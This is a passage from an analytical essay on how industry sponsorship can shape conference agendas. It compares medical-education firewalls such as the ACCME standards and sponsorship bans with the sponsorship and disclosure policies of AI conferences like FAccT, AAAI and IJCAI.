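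Later work shows that such records can reveal an imbalance in topics when researchers have a standard to compare them with. *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* examined 3,411 events about pain that three opioid manufacturers sponsored over four years. Mundipharma, which belonged to the family that owned the American opioid maker Purdue Pharma, sponsored 96% of them. Chronic pain was a prominent subject, although evidence did not support long-term opioid use for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Cancer pain and palliative care, for which opioids are an accepted treatment, came up less often. The standard in this case was medical evidence about when opioids were appropriate. However, about a third of the reports did not identify the event's focus, so the true balance may have been different.

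The companies stopped reporting events in 2015, according to *Quantifying Industry Spending on Promotional Events Using Open Payments Data*. Later Australian figures on payments to doctors, which Lexchin cites, leave out food and drink, which companies had provided at more than 90% of their events. A change in reporting rules can therefore make contact with industry look much rarer than it is.

Who reports the funding also matters. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* describes a study of health advocacy groups that received money from the drug company Eli Lilly. Lilly published the payments, but only 25% of the groups disclosed them, and only 10% acknowledged Lilly's funding of events. Companies also leave things out, as Coca-Cola's incomplete lists of researchers show, so it is safer to have records from both funders and recipients.

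### Disclosure at AI conferences

FAccT has gone further on disclosure than many computer science conferences. Since April 2022, members of its Executive Committee have had to publish their funding and other interests. They must also attest that they act as individuals and have received no instructions from employers or funders about the committee's decisions. The attestation addresses direct orders, but an employee who sincerely shares their company's view of which risks matter could still make it truthfully.

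When Barocas and Hildebrandt reviewed the policy in 2023, the much larger Steering Committee had no such requirement, even though it voted on whether to accept sponsors. They recommended that its members make the same statements, and separately proposed recusal rules.

FAccT also named its sponsors without saying how much each had given. It published the benefits at each level, but outsiders could not tell which benefits a particular sponsor had received. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed that the conference publish its budget online and list each sponsor's contribution separately. They also wanted it to announce confirmed sponsors as early as possible. They thought announcing them before the paper submission deadline would be ideal but unrealistic, so they suggested the deadline for registration or for final versions of papers instead. As of August 2023, the Steering Committee had not yet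 approved the recommendations.

Early disclosure would let people who object to a sponsor decide not to attend before they pay for travel. It could also shift the agenda, because the sponsor's critics are the most likely to stay away. The threat of a boycott might instead persuade organisers to refuse the sponsor. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

Other conferences had published less about sponsorship in 2023. Barocas and Hildebrandt found no sponsorship policy for ICML, AIES or CHI. NeurIPS had published sponsorship guidelines, and ACL had adapted FAccT's policy. The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law had published thoughtful questions about which sponsors to accept, but had disclosed nothing about its 2022 sponsors. ICML and NeurIPS have since published prices for their sponsorship tiers, so anyone who knows a sponsor's tier can estimate what it paid.

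Disclosing a conference's sponsors does not reveal the interests of the people who write about AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* examined *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 proposal which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the proposal's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. The proposal was updated in October 2024 with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but the note did not name the companies.

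Many AI researchers would already have known about these jobs, but a legislator's assistant might not. The proposal was meant for policymakers, so the omission was serious, though it doesn't show that the argument was wrong or that the companies had any part in it. The later note was too vague to help much, because readers could not tell which authors had ties or whether their companies would gain from slower regulation. Naming the companies would have been easy and more informative, though the coin-jar experiment suggests that readers might still not have discounted the argument by the right amount.

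### Whether disclosure can reveal a missing topic

Disclosing funding to audiences is not a very reliable remedy for content bias, and it does little about agenda shift, because listeners can discount only what they hear. Suppose a sponsor pays for 20 sound talks on technical faults, and they replace 20 talks on corporate conduct. Listeners who know about the money may treat the new talks more sceptically, but they will not learn what the missing speakers would have said. If the new talks are accurate, scepticism may even leave listeners worse informed.

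Researchers who combine records from many events are more likely to notice a gap, as they did with the opioid companies' events. For AI, they would need comparison conferences, because there is no agreed standard for how much attention each risk deserves. They would also need to know how much each sponsor gave, which Wang's count of sponsorship links could not show. The budget that Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed would have supplied those figures for FAccT every year.

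The budget would still not show whether money had changed the topics discussed. For that, researchers would also need to know what the conference rejected, whom it considered inviting, and whether a sponsor had suggested a subject or speaker. Organisers could publish the number of rejected papers on each topic without naming the authors. Even those records would not include papers that researchers never wrote because they could not get funding.

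## Rules that keep sponsors out of the programme

A conference can take a company's money and still try to keep the company out of its programme. Medicine has the most detailed rules for doing this. The ACCME, which accredits American providers of courses for doctors, adopted standards for commercial support in 1992 and rewrote them in 2004 and 2020. A provider that keeps breaking them can lose its accreditation, and doctors generally can't count unaccredited courses towards their licences.

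### How the ACCME's firewall works

Suppose a drug company wants to pay for a course on heart failure. ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) would allow this on the following conditions:

1. An accredited provider, such as a hospital or a medical school, runs the course. The ACCME does not accredit businesses that mainly make, market, sell or distribute healthcare products used by or on patients. It won't accredit their subsidiaries either, however carefully the parent company separates the two.
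2. The provider plans the course, picks the speakers and evaluates the results without any involvement from the company's owners or employees.
3. Everyone who controls the content tells the provider about all their financial ties to such companies in the past 24 months, however small. The provider turns away the companies' owners and employees. It takes steps to stop other people's ties from biasing the course, and tells the audience about the relevant ones.
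4. The company signs a written agreement and pays the provider, which decides how to spend the money. The company can't pay speakers or attendees directly, and the provider can't spend the money on attendees' travel or hotels.
5. The provider names the company to the audience before the course starts, but without showing its logo.
6. Nobody promotes the company's products in the room during the course or within 30 minutes of it.

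Company employees may still teach in three situations. They can speak on subjects unrelated to their employer's business, present basic research without recommending treatments, or show doctors how to use a device safely without advising them whether to use it.

### What prompted each revision

The 1992 standards followed 1990 Senate hearings on drug marketing. Citeline's *AMA/PMA Revised Marketing Codes Enforceability Questioned by Sen. Kennedy* reports that Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearings, asked whether companies and doctors could "heal themselves" or needed new laws. The ACCME already had guidelines from 1984, and drug company representatives were on the committee that met to consider revising them, according to Pink Sheet's *CME Symposia Sponsorship Standards Will Be Addressed by Industry-Medical Steering Committee*.

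Under the 1992 standards, providers were responsible for content, but they only had to disclose conflicts of interest, not resolve them. According to Psychiatric News' *Standards for Commercial Support Of CME Get Stricter*, a speaker could refuse to disclose as long as the provider told the audience about the refusal.

By 2003 that was no longer enough for Murray Kopelow, the ACCME's chief executive. He said in an interview, *Commercial Support for Continuing Medical Education* (Kopelow, 2003), that virtually every speaker seemed to have a relationship with industry. He thought it unrealistic to expect doctors to detect bias in a subject they had come to learn about. Drug companies' support for courses had also grown, by Carlat's figures, from $302 million in 1998 to $971 million in 2003.

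ACCME's *Standards for Commercial Support* (2004) listed six decisions that course providers had to make without company control, including identifying what doctors needed to learn and evaluating the course. Providers now had to resolve conflicts of interest before a course began and disqualify anyone who refused to disclose their own conflicts.

The ACCME accepted peer review of the content as an alternative to replacing speakers who had conflicts of interest. Replacing them would have been difficult. At the American College of Physicians' 2004 annual meeting, 29% of the teaching faculty reported a conflict, according to American Medical News. Carlat predicted that commercial education firms would exploit the peer review option by hiring reviewers who took no drug company money but knew that the firm paying them wanted its courses approved.

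The 2004 wording left another gap. It barred companies from requiring a provider to accept their advice on speakers or content as a condition of funding, but it did not stop the provider from asking for advice. *Use of Educational Grants by Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2007), a Senate Finance Committee report based on a survey of 23 drug companies, found that several had policies allowing employees to suggest speakers or topics only if a provider asked. The 2020 standards closed this gap by ruling out any company influence or involvement.

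The ACCME described the 2020 revision mainly as a way to simplify and modernise the rules. The revision added the 30-minute interval and stopped providers from sharing attendees' contact details with companies without each person's consent. It also required speakers to report financial ties from the previous 24 months instead of 12, though they no longer had to report their spouses' ties.

In November 2020, *Commercial Interests in Continuing Medical Education* objected that the ACCME accredited companies that sell electronic health-record software. Their courses teach only their own systems, and the article argued that this could influence what hospitals buy and put patients at risk. The gap remained in the standards released the next month, which named health-record companies among the organisations that may be accredited.

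This follows from the ACCME's definition, since hospitals use such software to keep records, not to treat patients. But a vendor has much the same reason as a drug company to favour its own product. "Software or game developers" are also on the eligible list, so the ACCME would presumably accept a general AI developer as a provider. An AI conference that copied these rules would need its own definition of a conflicted company.

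### Compliance and what it leaves out

Much of the evidence about the ACCME's firewall concerns whether providers followed it. The Senate report found that 18 of the 76 providers the ACCME reviewed in 2005 and 2006, or 24%, had broken at least one rule meant to ensure independence. One had let a company help choose presenters. But the ACCME began to base its decisions on the 2004 standards only in November 2006 (Kopelow, 2006, *Independence in Continuing Medical Education*), so most of the 18 providers had probably broken the older, weaker rules.

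The ACCME's checks could also miss a lot. It reviewed each provider every two, four or six years, usually on the basis of documents from 15 courses, and generally passed a provider if 80% of them complied. A provider could therefore pass with three bad courses out of 15. If 30% of a provider's courses broke the rules and the sample was random, the chance of finding three or fewer would be

0.7¹⁵ + 15 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁴ + 105 × 0.3² × 0.7¹³ + 455 × 0.3³ × 0.7¹² ≈ 0.30.

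Such a provider would pass almost a third of the time, even if the documents revealed every breach. A provider that failed could take up to nine years to lose its accreditation. These figures may reflect the period when the ACCME's oversight was weakest, because it sped up enforcement in 2009 and began building a website to collect data on courses and their funding, according to PharmaVOICE (2009).

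A more basic problem is that the reviewers read contracts and policies but don't appear to have assessed what speakers said. A provider could pass every check and still run courses that favoured its sponsors, so the ACCME's records can't show whether the firewall kept content fair. The council did not routinely look for evidence that teachers with company ties had compromised courses. That made it a weak defence for the industry association BIO to tell the ACCME in 2009 that it knew of no such evidence from the council.

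The studies that compared supported and unsupported courses under the 2004 rules, including Steinman's, relied on what attendees noticed. Kopelow had argued that the rules should be tighter because attendees were poor judges of bias. A study like Bowman's 1986 comparison of two sponsors' courses would be a much better test of content, but it would not test whether sponsorship affected the choice of subject.

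### The courses on low sexual desire

Meixel, Yanchar and Fugh-Berman (2015), in *Hypoactive sexual desire disorder*, examined a case in which the subject itself seems to have benefited the sponsor. Hypoactive sexual desire disorder is a diagnosis for persistently low sexual desire that causes distress or trouble in relationships. The drug company Boehringer Ingelheim was developing flibanserin, a failed antidepressant, to treat it in women. American law forbids companies to market a drug before it is approved but lets them promote awareness of the disease it would treat.

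In 2010, the year the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first considered flibanserin, Meixel and colleagues searched Google for free online courses on the disorder. They checked the first 100 results of each search and found 14 courses with a text component, all accredited. Boehringer Ingelheim had funded all 14 through educational grants, and 12 had at least one author with financial ties to the company.

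The researchers read every course and agreed on a list of common messages. The courses taught that the disorder was widespread and underdiagnosed, and that women might not realise they had it. They also taught that doctors should raise the subject themselves and that short questionnaires would help with diagnosis. Boehringer Ingelheim had developed one of those questionnaires, which had five yes-or-no questions. The courses also presented the lack of an approved drug as a problem.

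A course could convey all of this without breaking the firewall. The 2004 rules required a balanced view of treatments and banned product advertising, but there was no approved drug to advertise. Checking each course for favourable remarks about the sponsor's product, as Bowman did, might have found nothing.

In *Accreditation rules safeguard continuing medical education from commercial influence* (McMahon, 2016), the ACCME's chief executive, Graham McMahon, called several of the critics' claims misleading and unsupported. He particularly objected to the claim that accredited courses had become a key marketing tool, and replied that the ACCME's standards keep courses independent and free of commercial bias.

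McMahon had some grounds for complaint. Meixel and colleagues did not compare the sponsored courses with unsponsored ones, which might also have called the disorder common and underdiagnosed. The researchers knew who had paid for the courses and were looking for messages that could help with marketing. By searching only for free courses, they probably missed some that charged a fee because they had no sponsor. Fugh-Berman was also a paid expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over drug marketing. The study contains no evidence that Boehringer Ingelheim wrote or edited anything.

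But McMahon's answer assumes that a course is independent if the sponsor did not control it. The stronger evidence for the critics is that successive owners of drugs for this disorder paid for courses on it over the following years. Boehringer Ingelheim gave up on flibanserin after an FDA committee found little evidence that it worked, and sold it to Sprout Pharmaceuticals in 2011. A later search by Meixel and colleagues found three courses funded by Sprout. Valeant, which bought Sprout in 2015, funded MDedge's course *Hypoactive Sexual Desire Disorder (HSDD)*. In 2019 AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which owned a rival drug, paid for Omnia-Prova Education Collaborative's *Counseling Your Patients About Hypoactive Sexual Desire Disorder*.

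The courses may also have affected what doctors did. Meixel and colleagues cite a study in which live courses funded by Boehringer Ingelheim increased the share of clinicians who said they would screen for the disorder. The study came from Pri-Med, an education company that works for the industry and had an incentive to report success, and it measured intentions rather than behaviour. More screening would be good if the disorder is real and treatable. The critics doubt that it is, though many specialists in sexual health do not.

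### Choosing which proposals to fund

A sponsor doesn't need to touch a programme if it can choose which proposals to fund. Suppose education providers draft 100 courses without consulting any company, and ten of them are about one disease. Each course has a 20% chance of finding money from other sources, so without the company about 20 would go ahead, including two on the disease. If a drug company funds all ten courses on the disease, then ten of them and about 18 others go ahead. The disease's share rises from 10% to

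10 / (10 + 18) ≈ 36%,

although every provider chose its own topic, speakers and content.

Providers of medical education know what companies want. According to Psychiatric Times, the chief counsel to the US health department's inspector general told a Senate hearing in 2009 that companies publicised the general topics they would fund, and that providers often designed their applications to fit those topics. Most of the big drug companies in the 2007 Senate survey budgeted their grants by product or by disease. One let its marketing department decide whether a topic was of interest before its medical education staff saw the proposal.

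Companies still publish such calls. ACEhp's *RFP CGN and CGA Opportunities* lists one from AstraZeneca, with a November 2025 deadline, for education on a single kidney disease, IgA nephropathy. The first of the ACCME's six protected decisions was identifying what doctors need to learn. A provider that answers AstraZeneca's call still formally makes that decision, but only after the company has narrowed the options to one disease.

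Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group, predicted in comments on the FDA's draft policy for company-funded education that companies would "largely sponsor conferences favorable to their products". It also doubted that any rule could stop providers from believing that future money depended on pleasing the sponsor. Even if accreditors forbid agreements between sponsors and providers, they can't easily stop a provider from guessing what a sponsor would like.

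A pooled fund could do more, if it covered enough providers. The ACCME once proposed an independent body that would collect companies' money and distribute it among courses, so that no company could choose which proposals to support. MM+M reports that a coalition of medical advertising and communications companies accepted the idea only if ordinary grants continued alongside it. That condition would have defeated much of the fund's purpose, since a company that cared about a topic could still support it through a grant. Without the condition, companies might have given less, though nobody knows how much they would pay for education they couldn't choose.

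### What FAccT forbids and other AI conferences sell

FAccT's pooled fund covers only one conference. Its sponsors have no say over papers, tutorials, invited speakers, programme committees or best paper awards. FAccT also doesn't support sponsors' recruitment or promotional events, and asks sponsors not to use the attendee list to invite selected people to exclusive parties.

The large general conferences are more commercial. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) let sponsors of its January 2026 conference in Singapore choose from a list of benefits. IJCAI-ECAI 2026 also sold presentations.

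| | FAccT | AAAI-26 | IJCAI-ECAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's own talk | Not for sale | 30 minutes with a $20,000 package, 60 minutes with a $30,000 one | Presentation in the industry sessions, from $10,000 |
| Sponsor's own event | No recruitment or promotional events | Two-hour workshop with a $30,000 package; private reception with a $50,000 one | Exhibition stands |
| Awards | Sponsors have no say | Exclusive sponsorship of an award with a $30,000 package | None listed |
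| Paying for a chosen item | Forbidden | Wi-Fi, conference app, digital signs | Organisers will try to accommodate other forms of support |
| Recruitment | Opt-in contact list | Opt-in contact list | Job-matching access before the student reception, from $20,000 |

AAAI offered sponsors six one-hour talks, six half-hour talks and three workshops, up to 15 hours in total. That is very little at an eight-day conference with many sessions running at once, and AAAI labelled the talks as industry sessions. Sponsors bought all three workshops and three of the four award sponsorships. A sponsor could presumably use a workshop to present its own view of AI risk, but it is more likely to talk about its products and job openings, as sponsors do in such sessions elsewhere. An award sponsor gets its name on the prize, but AAAI's list doesn't offer it any say in who wins.

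AAAI held its industry talks in the poster hall, where researchers also present their work. The ACCME's 30-minute rule would make that hard to do at a medical course. FAccT would break the ACCME's rules in a smaller way, because it acknowledges sponsors with logos whose size depends on the price of the sponsorship.

FAccT's rules would have stopped the clearest cases of influence in the Coca-Cola emails. The company could not have obtained a session as part of a sponsorship agreement or bought the right to choose a keynote speaker. In their 2023 review, Barocas and Hildebrandt judged that the policy on sponsors' influence already seemed "up to the task", which is fair for direct influence on the programme.

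Sponsors can still influence a programme in other ways. Coca-Cola often paid speakers directly, which the ACCME's rules forbid for accredited courses and FAccT's sponsorship policy does not address. Organisers who need a sponsor's money next year may avoid offending it, even though the money goes into a common pot. Companies can also choose which conferences to fund. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledge that sponsors might support only conferences that match their interests, but the safeguards they list against a distorted research agenda are bans on direct influence and earmarking, and the disclosure of benefits, none of which affects a sponsor's choice of conference.

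In Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, Klaudia Jaźwińska similarly argues that by choosing which conferences to fund, companies help determine which ones have prestige, and so who submits papers to them. She does not claim that sponsors decide which papers get published. Her main example is a critical paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that NeurIPS rejected in 2021 with what Jaźwińska calls a dismissive review. One rejection is very weak evidence, because NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The argument is plausible without it, but nobody has measured the effect.

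A single conference can't close this route, however strict its rules. A fund shared by many AI conferences could, like the ACCME's proposed body, but companies that sponsor conferences to recruit would have little reason to pay into it, because they want to meet the people at particular conferences.

### Who guards the firewall

Rules that limit sponsors' influence from outside do little about organisers who have ties to sponsors. The ACCME bars company owners and employees from planning most courses because it considers them unable to set aside their company's interests, which they have a legal duty to serve. FAccT has no such ban. In 2023, 18 members of its Steering Committee had ties to frequent sponsors, and seven of those 18 were from Microsoft. Two of the six Executive Committee members also had such ties, one to Microsoft and the other to Google.

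Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed quotas for both committees. No organisation would have more than two members on the Steering Committee, so five of Microsoft's seven members would have had to leave. The Executive Committee would have no more than one member from industry. They also proposed barring members from voting on a potential sponsor if they worked for, received funding from or had family at the sponsor or one of its direct competitors.

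Extending the recusal rule to competitors is sensible, because companies such as Google and Microsoft share an interest in what FAccT discusses. But it could exclude many people. The count of 18 apparently rests on the affiliations members listed, so it would omit a professor whose laboratory runs on a company grant, even though the recusal rule would apply to that professor.

Recusal could also leave FAccT's Steering Committee with too few voters to decide on a disputed sponsor. The conference accepts the sponsor unless a majority votes against it, and the committee's vote counts only if more than half the members take part. With 72 members, at least 37 must vote. If all 18 members with company ties stood aside and the threshold stayed the same, 37 of the remaining 54 would have to vote, or 69% instead of 51%. If too few did, the decision would pass to the Executive Committee. FAccT could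 avoid raising the required turnout by basing the threshold only on members who are allowed to vote.

One argument against excluding company researchers altogether is that some of them know more than any outsider about how AI products fail, and some are critics. In 2021 FAccT suspended its relationship with Google after the company fired two leaders of its AI ethics team, who had been studying bias in its systems. This supports both sides, since it shows that employees can be independent and that their employer can dismiss them.

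FAccT's current sponsorship policy includes a disclaimer that the review recommended, which says that accepting an organisation's money does not imply endorsement. The policy has no recusal rule or quotas. Even if FAccT adopted both, they would apply to the committees that govern the conference and vote on sponsors, not to the programme committee, which helps decide which papers appear. Barocas and Hildebrandt suggested similar disclosure and representation rules for the programme committee, although that committee was outside their mandate.

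## Refusing, limiting or replacing company money

Conference organizers who don't trust the firewall between sponsors and the program can refuse company money, cap it or raise money elsewhere. There is good evidence that doctors prescribe differently when drug companies have less access to them, but it concerns sales visits and gifts, not conferences.

### Limits on sales visits and gifts

Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres restricted visits by drug companies' sales representatives. Ian Larkin, George Loewenstein and colleagues compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centres with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no restrictions. Before the restrictions, promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3%. Afterwards, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18) relative to the comparison group, a relative decline of 8.7%.

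Rea (2017) reports in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* that Larkin said the study could not definitively prove that the policies caused the change. But coincidence is an unlikely explanation, given the 19 separate policies and the large comparison group.

Strict policies seem to have worked much better than lax ones. Eleven centres limited gifts and representatives' access to their buildings, and had a way to enforce these rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of these eleven centres, but at only one of the other eight centres. No centre barred visits completely, and the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Enforcement can't be taken for granted, because researchers may not know the rules. Lexchin cites interviews at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, in which fewer than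 half of the clinical researchers could describe their institution's conflict-of-interest policy.

Gift rules at medical schools may affect doctors for years after they graduate. King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, studied 14 schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared doctors who graduated before each school's policy with those who graduated after it, and used graduates of 20 schools without a policy at the time to allow for general trends. They looked at how often these doctors chose one of three new psychiatric drugs over older ones in 2008 and 2009.

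| New drug | Odds ratio for doctors trained under a gift policy | 95% confidence interval | Doctors in the study who prescribed it at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine (a stimulant) | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.88 | 681 of 2,449 |
| Paliperidone (an antipsychotic) | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.85 | 102 of 1,172 |
| Desvenlafaxine (an antidepressant) | 1.54 | 0.79 to 3.03 | 345 of 4,981 |

The first two results are large but less secure than they look. Lisdexamfetamine made up 7.4% of stimulant prescriptions among doctors who graduated before the policies and 5.9% among those who graduated after. At the comparison schools, the shares were 8.3% for earlier graduates and 9.1% for later ones. Those figures give an odds ratio of about 0.71, so adjustments for differences such as the doctors' specialties produce much of the apparent effect. The paliperidone result depends on only 102 doctors. But many of the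 schools adopted their policies because of state laws or military rules, which makes it less likely that they simply attracted students who already distrusted drug companies.

None of the three drugs was a breakthrough, so patients probably lost little if doctors were slow to adopt them. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, also found that doctors adopted new drugs more slowly where rules restricted marketing. If a new drug were much better than the old ones, that delay would harm patients.

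AI researchers don't prescribe drugs, so these studies are a poor guide to what would happen if an AI conference refused sponsors. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule against companies paying for individual researchers' travel or dinners.

### The psychiatrists' ban

The American Psychiatric Association voted in March 2009 to phase out company-funded symposia at its annual meeting. At an earlier meeting in Philadelphia, companies paid about $50,000 per symposium to control whose papers appeared and help shape the presentations, according to KFF Health News' *Drug Industry Marketing Tactics During Psychiatrists Conference Raise Concern*.

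The association had since added safeguards. In *Testimony of the American Psychiatric Association*, Scully (2009) told a Senate committee that the association previewed speakers' slides, sent monitors to every session and listened to recordings if anyone complained of bias. But the board decided that the symposia still "did not provide a clear separation between education and marketing", according to *Industry-Supported Symposia to Be Phased Out* in Psychiatric News.

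There were 46 company-funded programmes in 2006, 28 in 2008 and 11 in 2009, out of more than 549 educational programmes at the meeting. Scully credited the vote with the drop between 2008 and 2009. But Psychiatric News reported that only 11 symposia were scheduled by late March, the month of the vote, so companies or organisers had probably started to withdraw before the vote.

Scully estimated the lost revenue at about $1.5 million. Drug companies had supplied $14 million of the association's 2007 budget, or 28%, according to American Medical News. The association therefore gave up roughly a tenth of its drug company income and about 3% of its budget.

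Companies soon had other ways to reach the same audience. In 2010 the meeting again hosted "product theaters", 30-minute promotional sessions supported by five companies (Psychiatric News' *Hear From Industry Reps*). By 2012 companies could also plan their own evening programmes at the meeting's hotels (Psychiatric News' *Supported Informational Programs to Be Held in Philadelphia*). The first was on the treatment of schizophrenia. Staff at the American Psychiatric Foundation reviewed these programmes, which could not be promotional and did not count towards doctors' education credits. The American Psychiatric Association's *2025 Exhibitor Prospectus/Rules and Regulations* (2024) lists product showcases, three evenings of "Therapeutic Updates" and advertising that covers one side of a shuttle bus for $28,500.

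The ban separated company sessions from accredited ones, and the meeting still drew 11,065 psychiatrists and other professionals in 2024. But company-funded research stayed in the scientific programme. Srijan Sen and Maya Prabhu examined 278 drug comparisons from the 2009 and 2010 meetings, 195 of which had industry support. Without knowing who had funded each study, they judged whether its results favoured the drug it was designed to test. Medical Xpress' *Bias found in mental health drug research presented at major psychiatric meeting* (2012) reports that 97.4% of the industry-supported studies favoured that drug, compared with 68.7% of the others. Companies may have withheld poor results or tested drugs that were already likely to succeed.

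Nobody seems to have compared the meeting's topics before and after the ban. They may not have changed much, because Scully promised replacement sessions covering many of the same topics. A smaller study provides some evidence of how company money affects topics. Katz, Goldfinger and Fletcher compared two educational programmes that ran at the same time, in or before 2002. A medical school planned one without industry support, and a communications company designed the other with money from several drug companies. According to Community Catalyst's *Policy Guide for Academic Medical Centers and Medical Schools*, the sponsored programme covered a narrower range of topics and gave more attention to the sponsors' newly approved products. Such direct evidence is rare, but this comes from a single pair of programmes with different organisers.

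### Michigan's ban

The University of Michigan's medical school went further than the psychiatrists by refusing, from January 2011, all company money for its accredited courses, including fees for exhibition stands. It was the first American medical school to do so, and gave up about $1 million a year, MM+M reported.

A guide from Community Catalyst, a consumer group that wanted such bans, quotes the school's dean, James Woolliscroft, as saying that Michigan had "proved that high-quality CME doesn't depend on industry support". But Woolliscroft had made the decision himself, and the guide gives no figures on the courses' quality, attendance or content. In *The Only Interest to Be Considered*, Pitts called the policy short-sighted and noted that the school expected to offer somewhat fewer courses. Michigan seems to have found the ban workable, since a later statement from University of Michigan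 Health says that it still does not accept industry funding for continuing medical education.

Institutions that gave up company money saved by using their own rooms instead of hotels, serving plainer food and inviting local speakers. Susquehanna Health, a group of four hospitals in Pennsylvania, also raised its fees and dropped expensive courses that few people attended. These savings can also change the programme, because a local doctor may cover different subjects from the visiting specialist they replace. A study of a ban on company money would therefore have to separate the effect of losing the sponsor from the effect of having less money.

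### What happened when commercial support fell

Defenders of commercial support warned that education would become scarcer and more expensive without it. In the United States, support fell by 40% between 2007 and 2011. In the table, the funding figures for 2007 and 2011 come from Community Catalyst, and the later funding figures and all the attendance data come from ACCME (2026). The last column counts every attendance, so a doctor who takes five courses counts five times.

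| Year | Commercial support | Share of income | Educational activities | Attendances by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1.25 billion | 48% | 162,869 | 11.4 million |
| 2011 | $752 million | 32% | 132,768 | 13.7 million |
| 2015 | $694 million | 28% | 148,227 | 14.2 million |
| 2025 | $842 million | 22% | 242,511 | 21.9 million |

The number of activities fell by 18% between 2007 and 2011, so the warning had some basis, though the financial crisis may have been partly responsible. But physician attendances rose by 21% over the same period, and the number of activities later passed its old peak. Total income reached a record $3.85 billion in 2025. Only 7% of that year's activities had commercial support, but they were large and accounted for 22% of physician attendances.

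These figures refute the claim that education would collapse if commercial support fell sharply, but they don't show what would happen if it ended entirely. They are also weak evidence about conferences, because much of the growth came from online material, and live courses made up only 8% of physicians' attendances in 2025.

Company money has declined much less than the table suggests, because companies also pay for advertising and exhibition stands. Tabas and Baron (2012), in *Commercial funding of accredited continuing medical education*, added this income to commercial support and found that the combined share fell from 62% in 2004 to 49% in 2010. By the same measure, it was 44% in both 2015 and 2025. Income from advertising and exhibits rose from $390 million to $847 million over that decade. Fletcher's figure of 60% for 2006 probably included both kinds of money, and if so, it should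 be compared with 44%, not 22%. Some exhibitors are publishers and recruiters, so not all of this money comes from drug and device makers.

In 2008 a report from the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation recommended ending commercial funding of medical education within five years. UCSF's *As Industry Funding for Medical Education Fades, New Opportunities for Improvements Arise* (2012) reported a prediction by a group of San Francisco physicians that this funding would keep falling. It did fall as a share of income, but the amount rose.

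In the survey of 770 clinicians by Tabas, Boscardin and colleagues, only 42% were willing to pay higher fees to reduce or eliminate commercial support. I.M. Matters' *Physicians wary of commercially supported CME, but loath to cut it* (2011) reports that physicians spent about $1,400 a year on courses in 2007 and would have paid about $3,500 without company money. Yet total registration fees rose by 59% between 2015 and 2025, so doctors or their employers did pay more.

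In August 2023, India's medical regulator proposed a much stricter ban, which would have stopped drug companies from sponsoring medical conferences and made it an offence for doctors to attend a sponsored one. It withdrew the rules after doctors protested. Pai, Jeyaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Pill Pushers or Partners in Progress*, predict that such a ban would have raised fees, drastically cut the number of conferences and excluded doctors who couldn't afford to attend. They offer no data for this, and no country they looked at had tried it. Their concern about fees is reasonable, especially where doctors earn less than in the United States. They weaken their case by asking how a company's conference stand differs from a Pepsi commercial, because nobody expects a Pepsi commercial to be impartial education.

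### FAccT's refusal of Google and Meta

FAccT is the clearest case of an AI conference turning sponsors away. Google's ethical AI team lost both its leaders in the months before the 2021 conference. Timnit Gebru, who had helped found FAccT, said Google fired her in December 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had supported Gebru, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Times Higher Education reported both sides' accounts.

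A little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal, FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor. A co-chair told VentureBeat that the conference's Executive Committee had decided the sponsorship "would not be in the best interests of the community". DeepMind, which has the same parent company, remained a sponsor. The conference still welcomed research by Google's current and former staff, and kept Gebru's paper on its programme.

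In 2022 FAccT's Steering Committee voted on possible sponsors and rejected Google and Meta. Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that such votes might single out companies that had recently been in the news, even if other companies were similar. The procedure encourages this because a returning sponsor faces a vote only if at least two committee members object, and members are more likely to object to a company whose misconduct they have just read about.

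The record since then supports the reviewers' worry. FAccT refused money from Google in 2022 but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, and by 2025 it listed Meta as a supporter. The committee may have had good reasons to change its mind about Meta, or the controversy may have faded.

Barocas and Hildebrandt considered writing detailed criteria for sponsors but decided against it. They thought the criteria would unfairly exclude some sponsors, miss others that should be excluded and lead to legalistic disputes. Sponsors that passed could also claim that the conference had approved of their conduct. They knew of no conference that had adopted the rigorous criteria demanded by the campaign against Palantir's sponsorship. They preferred to leave the first decision to the organisers and to refuse only sponsors that worked against the conference's goals. The conference would also state explicitly that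 accepting a sponsor was not an endorsement.

That seems sensible, but it leaves the inconsistency in place. A simple rule to accept or refuse companies with the same owner together would help. It would have cost FAccT another $75,000 in 2022.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the refusals changed what people discussed at FAccT. Even a careful study might find no change, because the conference switched sponsors but still relied on the same kind of funder. DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI all paid for the top tier in 2022.

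### Caps on company money

Capping each sponsor's share of funding makes it easier for a conference to refuse a sponsor's demands, because it can afford to lose that sponsor's money. Barocas and Hildebrandt proposed that no single sponsor should supply more than 20% of FAccT's sponsorship. As of August 2023, the Steering Committee had not yet approved the proposal.

The cap would barely have affected the 2022 conference. Its four largest sponsors each gave $75,000 of the $365,000, or 20.5%. Another $10,000 from anyone else would have brought them all down to exactly 20%. Without new money, each of the four would have had to cut its contribution to $65,000:

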